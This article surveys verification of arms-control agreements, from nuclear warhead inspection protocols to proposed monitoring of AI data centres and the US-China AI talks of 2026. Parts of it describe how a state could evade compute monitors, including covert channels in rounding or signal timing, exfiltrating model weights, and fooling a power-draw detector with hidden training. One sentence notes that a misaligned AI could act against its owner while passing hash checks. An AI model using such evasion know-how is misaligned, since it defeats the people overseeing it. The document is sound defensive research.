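Rivals can post smaller bonds if they divide an agreement into stages. Suppose cheating on the whole agreement would gain 50, but cheating at any one of ten stages gains only 5. If the chance of detection before the next stage begins is 0.8, a bond of 6.25 is enough, and both sides can reuse it at each stage. This fails if one stage is decisive, for example if a state can hide its last few missiles and those are enough to win.

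Bonds are better suited to promises such as moving a satellite out of another's way. Telescopes can confirm the manoeuvre, the fuel has a known price, and neither state gains much by cheating. Two operators could each lock up a deposit in advance, and the contract could use the deposits to compensate whichever one moved.

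## Nuclear warhead inspection without revealing the design

A bond or any other penalty deters cheating only if someone is likely to detect it. If two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors must be able to tell real warheads from fakes. They could measure a warhead's radiation in detail, but the measurements would also reveal its design. Nuclear states want to keep their designs from rivals. They also couldn't show them to most of the world's inspectors, because Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

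Treaties between the United States and Russia have so far avoided the problem. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these treaties limited deployed long-range weapons, which inspectors can track through missile silos, submarines and bombers. Inspectors can't track stored warheads this way. A state that promised to dismantle 1,000 of them could hand over 1,000 dummies and keep the real ones.

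### Who controls the instrument

The host, who owns the warheads and is the prover, worries that a measuring instrument will record the design or secretly transmit it. The inspector, the verifier, worries that the host has rigged the instrument so that dummies pass as real warheads. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check that an instrument leaks nothing "certification" and the inspector's check that it works as designed "authentication".

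The two checks conflict because either side could tamper with the instrument while alone with it. The host won't let a device leave the site after it has measured a warhead, but the inspector can't be sure that a device left there hasn't been tampered with. An evaluator has much the same problem when sending secret test questions to a protected chip in an AI company's building.

The usual compromise is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows only whether it passed. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that either side could still abuse the device.

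### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Each state would choose what to submit but could never take it back, so the scheme would have been a commitment device as well as an inspection. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, writes that every measurement method the parties considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on an information barrier that would check a sealed container in three steps:

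1. A gamma-ray detector looks for plutonium and compares two of its isotopes (forms of the element with different masses). Weapons-grade material has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
2. A neutron detector, combined with the gamma-ray readings, measures the mass of the plutonium.
3. A computer compares the results with agreed thresholds and displays only a pass or a fail.

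An enclosure would keep signals from getting in or out, and a watchdog circuit would disable the device if anyone opened it.

The parties also had to decide how much cheating they needed to catch. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they planned to detect a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, which they thought could signal a strategic change. For example, if 10 of 1,000 containers held fakes, inspectors who measured 260 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

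However, the barrier could not show that a container held a warhead, and the parties had decided not to attempt this. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass. The host would also know exactly which kinds of cheating the device would miss. For example, if the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, a host could remove half the plutonium from a 4-kilogram component and still pass.

Security rules required the host country to manufacture the inspection device. The IAEA planned to test it with plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. But someone could rig a device to handle the test samples correctly and then pass a fake once a hidden trigger was activated. Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task. In late 2001, the parties were still arranging contracts for the first complete plutonium system.

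### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007, Britain and Norway began trying to solve the authentication problem by designing a barrier together, and each country built a prototype from the joint design. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a radiation detector connected to a box of ordinary electronic parts. A green light meant the container held the declared material, and a red light meant it held too little or none. The box then deleted its data.

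Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module and could take the removed one apart to check it. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data and controlled which light came on, because it might still hold secrets.

The prototypes had their first field test in June 2009, in an exercise in which a fictional country dismantled a nuclear bomb. Norway played the nuclear state and Britain sent the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, wrote on numbered notepads that the host checked, and watched the host's staff take the measurements. Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area and nobody authenticated it during the exercise.

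Norway played the inspector in a second exercise, held in 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the organisers told the host to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host would not explain how the containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement. They left without a workable inspection plan, although the two countries are allies and both wanted the exercise to succeed.

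The team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. By 2015, the improved barrier could confirm in the laboratory that a sample contained weapons-grade plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom still stressed that it was a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection.

### A measurement with nothing to hide

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a measurement that would never record the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced for digital data in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

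Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what that number was because he never saw how many marbles were already in those buckets.

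*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A neutron beam passes through the warhead to detectors behind it, and denser parts block more of the beam, as in an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel, so each tube keeps a running total of the neutrons it has recorded. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

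Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection could work. In the simplest case, the inspector compares one item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host privately measures how many bubbles a warhead of this type produces in each detector, for many angles and neutron energies.
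2. Still in private, the host prepares two sets of detectors for each angle and energy. Each detector starts with enough bubbles to bring the expected total to an agreed number, such as 1,200. This starting amount is called the preload, and an opaque cover hides it.
3. The inspector chooses an angle and an energy, then decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the inspected item.
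4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and each side monitors it with its own equipment.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. The item passes if every detector shows about 1,200.

Invented numbers for three detectors show what happens with a real warhead and with a dummy:

| Detector | Preload | Real warhead adds | Total | Dummy adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,400 |
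| Middle | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Right | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees 1,200 on every detector, which is also what empty detectors would show with nothing in the beam. Since the inspector could have predicted this result, it reveals nothing about the warhead.

Random variation in the counts could also reveal the design. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a total of 1,200 varies by about 35. If the left detector always started with exactly 500 bubbles, only the 700 from the warhead would vary, by about 26. An inspector who saw many results could use that smaller spread to estimate the warhead's count. The host therefore makes the preloads with neutrons too, so that they vary in the same way and the total always varies by about 35.

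### Why the inspector chooses at random

A host with a dummy could try to prepare a preload that matches the dummy. But if both preloads match the same item, whether the dummy or the real reference warhead, the other item gives an uneven result. The host's best plan is to prepare one preload for each item and hope that the inspector pairs them correctly, which happens half the time.

With new preloads and a new random choice in each round, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection five times in a row is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, so the inspector catches the cheat with about 97% probability. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give a slightly more cautious figure of 95% confidence after five rounds.

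This assumes that a mismatch always shows up. Let β be the chance that a mismatched object passes anyway, and n the number of objects, including the reference. Philippe and colleagues show that the chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

With two objects and β at 10%, a cheating host escapes detection in at most 55% of single rounds and about 5% of five-round inspections. With ten objects, the single-round limit falls to 19%. The host could present nine dummies with nine matching preloads, but all the preloads would match their objects only if the inspector happened to put the one correct preload behind the reference warhead.

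Cheating also puts the secret design at risk. If the wrong preload ends up behind the reference warhead, the uneven result contains information about that warhead's design. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent. An honest host also has reason to worry, because a badly prepared preload would leak information in the same way.

### Tests with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes, each about 5 centimetres wide, under a metal hood. Seven detectors stood in a row behind it. They then measured an identical pattern and four altered ones, with ten exposures of each.

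| Object | Chance that a valid object would look at least this uneven |
|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 47% |
| Mirror image | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than 1 in a million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last result is the most worrying. If the two sides rejected any object that scored below 5%, they would catch this fake but also reject one genuine warhead in 20. With a 1% limit, the fake would pass. More bubbles or repeated tests would help, and so would other neutron energies, which can better distinguish materials that block the beam to a similar degree. In an earlier simulation of a simplified plutonium component, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams or a switch to lead.

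The experiment used one angle, one energy and no nuclear material. It supports the physics of the method but gives little evidence of how well the method would detect a dummy that a state had spent years designing.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes a competing approach, which aims to check an object's shape and isotopes at the same time. In 2018 researchers at MIT tested a version of it on stand-in objects and could tell the genuine ones from the fakes.

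### The reference warhead and the undeclared ones

The protocol shows only that an item matches the reference. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy passes. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem.

Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile or other active delivery system that the inspectors pick. A state that put dummies on its deployed missiles would weaken its defences, so a warhead from one is probably real. But this works only for types that are still deployed, and each type would need its own reference. Both sides would also have to guard the reference for as long as inspections continued. Princeton University (2016) lists other open questions, including how to store the preloads so that the inspector trusts them and the host's secrets stay safe. Another is whether neutron beams are safe to use on real warheads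 in sensitive buildings.

Even a perfect comparison applies only to objects the host presents. A state could dismantle 500 genuine warheads under inspection and hide 500 more in a mine. Verification of AI chips has the same gap.

Cryptographic commitments could help states track declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines them with zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. In a simple version, a state publishes a hash of each warhead's record. Inspectors later choose a site, and the state reveals the records for that site. The state can't change the records undetected after learning which site was chosen, so an extra warhead there would expose a false declaration. Because the two sides might not trust each other's hash functions, the protocol combines several, including one that follows a Russian standard.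 So far the protocol exists only as a software prototype, and it can't help inspectors find sites they don't already know about.

### Why no treaty has used these methods

No US-Russian treaty has required inspectors to authenticate individual warheads. New START, the most recent, limited deployed warheads. Its inspectors could count the covered objects on a missile without proving what was inside.

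The Trilateral Initiative came closest to producing an agreement that needed an information barrier. Its final report found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, and by November 2001 the two governments had almost agreed on a model text. Shea blames its end mainly on the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors. He also mentions obscure technical disagreements and a separate plutonium deal that drew attention away. Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project, so he had reason to defend the technical work, and his 2001 report said significant work remained before both sides could accept the equipment. Still, the governments ended the project before it was clear whether the equipment would succeed. Shea and Rockwood think the model text could still be the basis for an agreement.

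The zero-knowledge protocol appeared in June 2014, three months after Russia annexed Crimea. Glaser and colleagues had argued for developing such methods early, so they would be ready for the next negotiations. Norway and the United Kingdom found that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable in practice. Both points seem right, because researchers can settle the physics in advance, but only negotiators can decide which warheads to compare and what access to allow.

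The United States and Russia currently have little to negotiate over. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

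After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

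On 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say that the arms control dialogue would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). China rejects three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries, and better inspection methods would not remove that objection.

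## Proposals to verify what AI data centres are doing

The owner of an AI data centre would face much the same problem as the owner of a warhead. The evidence that it was keeping an agreement would include its models, its code and its customers' data. A data centre is also harder to inspect than a warhead, because it may handle billions of requests a day and its chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds.

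### Rules that states might want to check

States might agree not to train any model above a certain size, to deploy only models that have passed agreed safety tests, or to pause development altogether. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions other claims a state might have to support, such as what it uses its AI for and how fast its computers are. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) adds a ban on certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

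Many proposals measure a model's size by the number of operations used to train it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls a limit on this number a compute threshold. Inspectors would have to account for all computing power beyond the threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A total like this reveals little about what the chips did. At full speed, 200,000 Nvidia A100 chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three weeks, whether they were training a banned model or answering customers' questions. A total also can't show whether someone is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because that takes the same computation as permitted use.

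Even the total is hard to measure from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work a power meter could rule out. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, and the operator controls all three. In the worst case on A100 chips, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to about 6% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions.

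A complete shutdown is easier to check than a pause in development, since a data centre that draws almost no power can't be training a large model. A pause would probably let existing models keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training.

### Six layers, or a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. A state must show that its declared work ran as claimed, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of checks. A full version of any layer could verify all four parts, and several layers together would cover each other's weaknesses.

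| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chips log their own activity | Rivals may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work accounts for all activity | The analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
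| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A state may pick loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start with them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the other three until research makes substantial progress. They consider only violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This excludes many smaller violations, even though a few people with a powerful model might do serious harm with far fewer chips.

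*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms rapidly reduce the computing power needed, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. The paper mainly proposes that each data centre contain simple, single-purpose monitoring devices and that states set up a jointly verified data centre where they could check declared work without exposing it.

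Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons. Five years may be optimistic even for data centres, because the Trilateral Initiative worked for six years on a much simpler device for measuring plutonium and never put it into use.

Other estimates vary by tool. Ansari cites a forecast that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research, but said inspectors could start counting chips and installing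 cameras immediately.

### A network tap that sends out only hashes

Cankaya's design, a working draft posted on the forum LessWrong, is meant for existing data centres. He wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. It works as follows:

1. The two sides seal off a group of chips so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For models that answer requests, a group could be a few hundred chips.
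2. A network tap copies the traffic on these cables and computes a hash of each small batch. It runs no software and doesn't interpret the data.
3. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and a list of what it says each batch contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The prover feeds the data into an isolated room in its own building. If anything is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check.
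6. Computers in the room rerun the work, compare the output with the record and look for violations.
7. The room releases only an agreed answer. If there is a problem, this could be just the hashes of the suspicious data.

The hashes are cryptographic commitments, so the prover can't rewrite its records later. Each side would be the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in its rival's.

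Remote attestation would be simpler, but it depends on the chip maker and on hardware that attackers broke in 2025. Cankaya thinks rivals should stop trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. In his design, the isolated room contains at least three computers from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree.

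The network tap needs a different safeguard, because the prover must let a device it doesn't trust read its traffic. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes itself, so it would notice anything extra. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the prover runs a relay that resends them on a new schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the relay hasn't altered the hashes. Both sides therefore need to inspect only glass, cables and other simple parts that contain no logic where a backdoor could be hidden.

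A computer simple enough to trust may be too slow to rerun a large model. It can pass the job to an ordinary AI chip without revealing the output the prover claimed. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the output it would need to copy.

The isolated room could still leak information. A dishonest computer inside it could disagree with the others on purpose, and the verifier would learn one bit from the resulting failure. Cankaya proposes a limit on such failures. He considers even a few leaked bits serious because the verifier's computer handles model weights and customer data.

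### How many workloads to check

Suppose the verifier checks a random share s of all workloads, and checking a forbidden one always exposes it. If the prover runs m forbidden workloads, the probability that all of them go undetected is (1 − s)<sup>m</sup>. If the verifier checks 0.1% of workloads, the probability that 5,000 forbidden ones all go undetected is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%.

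| Share checked | 100 forbidden workloads all escape | 1,000 all escape | 5,000 all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically never |

The verifier could instead check a fixed number of workloads. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all workloads broke the rules. This holds for a data centre of any size, so the method appears to need very few resources.

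But 0.1% of requests can be a large number. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day. Even if 3,000 checks found no violations, there could still be about 17 million forbidden requests a day. To have the 99.3% probability above of catching at least one of 5,000 forbidden requests, the verifier would have to rerun about 17 million requests a day.

A small sample is therefore good at exposing activity that takes up a noticeable share of a fleet, such as a large influence campaign, but much worse at finding the few hundred requests that someone might need to design a weapon. The prover's list of contents can help, because the verifier can concentrate on the types of work that worry it most.

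### Deterring a covert cheat

Cankaya adopts a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. As with a bond, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. Here, though, the penalty would be the other states' response, such as sanctions or abandoning the agreement.

Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying until something works, a covert one has to stay hidden every time, so several imperfect checks may be enough. If three independent checks each catch half of all attempts to cheat, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. However, a state could rehearse on a copy of the equipment and cheat only once it had a method that beat all three.

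The hashes also let the verifier audit old records later with better tools, so cheating that goes unnoticed now could still be detected by future software. This deters cheating only if the punishment arrives in time. For example, the prospect of an audit in three years would do little to deter a state that expects to gain a decisive lead within a year.

The model also assumes that the cheat cares about being caught. One commenter on the post pointed out that a misaligned AI might not care, and could act against its owner while producing traffic that passes every hash check.

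### Fraud or fault

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or the screening software may have misclassified a borderline case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If states routinely excuse mismatches as faults, a state that cheats can claim that its mismatches were faults too. If they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

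Suppose the verifier checks 17 million requests a day, and a fault makes one in a million checks of honest requests fail. The verifier would then see an average of 17 mismatches a day. A prover that runs 5,000 forbidden requests adds about five more. The verifier has almost certainly sampled some of the forbidden requests, but a day with 22 mismatches wouldn't stand out, because the daily count already varies by about four.

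Repeating a failed check would help, since a random error in the isolated room is unlikely to happen twice, but it would not explain an error in the original computation. Cankaya wants long tests to establish which faults are normal, followed by an agreed series of steps that reveal more and more until the two sides can tell fraud from malfunction, but he doesn't specify the steps.

The problem is worse for rules that require judgement. A computer can compare two hashes exactly, but only a person or another AI can decide whether a conversation about viruses is medical research or weapons work. Commenters on the post argued that AI inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could let these accumulate until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya's design does not yet have a good solution to this. States could reduce the problem by preferring rules that a computer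 can check exactly, such as a list of approved models.

### Rerunning the work exactly

AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A rerun may then produce slightly different text even if the prover was honest. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can use them to hide messages.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. Even at that rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a large model, in less than three days.

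The remedy is to reproduce the original calculation exactly, which would require the prover to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. One commenter objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match, and that making every component predictable would slow honest work so much that companies would avoid monitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering requests, but not for training models.

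Training is also harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data, and the sealed group may have to include the whole data centre. Cankaya suggests starting with models in use and auditing new models after training. This approach would leave a serious gap in an agreement meant mainly to limit training.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated room, so no computer controlled by the verifier would handle the prover's secrets. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,000 checks a day would occupy 28 chips, but 17 million would occupy about 158,000, nearly four fifths of the fleet in his example. He expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proofs have been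 catching up with the most advanced models, and that it is increasingly plausible they will be fast enough to keep up in the coming years.

### Hidden data centres

As with hidden warheads, none of this applies to a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya leaves the problem out of his design and thinks the solution is more political than technical.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and then check that it stays where its owner says it is. They warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to start with the owners' declarations and confirm them through inspections. *How to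 Catch a GPU* leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics chips, which would be far harder to track, to break an agreement.

### Tests in 2026

The most encouraging results so far come from measuring the electric current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during normal work, and trained a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between permitted work and hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and in one case the success rate fell to 43% when the training was disguised in an unfamiliar way.

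At that rate, 200,000 chips would set off more than half a million false alarms a day, though one false alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. The operator could also sabotage the detector by secretly training a model while the verifier recorded supposedly normal work. About 90 seconds of training, added to 28 minutes of recordings, stopped the detector from noticing one form of hidden training without causing any alarms. Kimpson's model was small, and he did not test the detector against an operator that adjusted its disguise to fool it.

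The network tap is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, but their design still needs testing on real hardware. Their software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing equipment already does similar jobs at full speed. The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

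No one has yet reported a serious attempt to break a complete system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review by Amodo, which found that such attacks on rerun-based systems had not started. The review also found that work on physical security and on the safe installation of taps was behind schedule. Lucid Computing plans to spend 18 months testing its system on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The company says this system will not be good enough for a treaty.

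## The US-China AI talks of 2026 and the barriers to verification between states

An agreement on AI data centres would need to cover the United States and China above all. The two governments discussed AI risks several times in 2026 and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to let anyone check what either is doing.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts a planned dialogue on AI among the summit's most important results, but notes that only Beijing announced it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but doesn't mention AI.

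On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

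On 26 September, the week of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

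The White House did not define what counts as an incident under the US-China channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

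Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Accounts of the result differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safety measures but did not settle what superintelligence means. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says they disagreed, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi wanting the technology to stay under human control.

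The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

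Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so the compact may lack either American support or the checks.

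### An alert is not an inspection

An incident channel does not let states verify what they tell each other. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake. If Washington warns Beijing within minutes, China is less likely to treat the break-in as an attack. But a government that had ordered the break-in could send the same warning. To tell the two cases apart, China would need evidence such as the agent's instructions and logs, but these could reveal how the agent works and which weaknesses it exploited.

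A missing alert is just as hard to interpret, because the state may have had no incident, missed one or decided to hide it. The UN brief on verification similarly argues that national laws requiring AI developers to report on their own systems don't replace external oversight.

A channel can still prevent an accident from escalating when both sides want to avoid a fight, and officials who already know each other will probably use it better. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency.

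Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the checking that the governments had left out. It examines how to turn AI governance goals into specific, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods that Baker and colleagues and others have proposed, interviews and whistleblower programmes would fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and chips that log their own activity under infrastructure.

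Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They don't present any of the methods as ready for a treaty. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools in a way that both trust. The paper gives officials in both governments a shared list of options to discuss.

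### Secrecy and distrust of the tools

Secrecy rules could stop the two governments from agreeing on what to check. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies are developing a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities to determine which models the government wants to examine before release. Asia Society explains that publishing the test's thresholds could reveal how the United States attacks and defends computer networks. American officials therefore couldn't easily tell China which models they consider dangerous, let alone ask to run the same test on Chinese models.

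Even with trusted hardware, someone would need legal authority to put classified questions into a machine that a rival could reach. RAND found that laws on satellite data make no exception for encrypted data, and secrecy laws may well make none either. Intelligence agencies also have reasons to resist. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency (NSA) to insist on a major role in assessing models. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so if a model found a new way into Chinese computers, the agency might prefer to use it rather than disclose it.

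Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect American hardware, and US officials are suspicious of China in turn. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised, according to The Straits Times. Even an unproven accusation like this could make it harder for either government to accept a company's chip as a root of trust.

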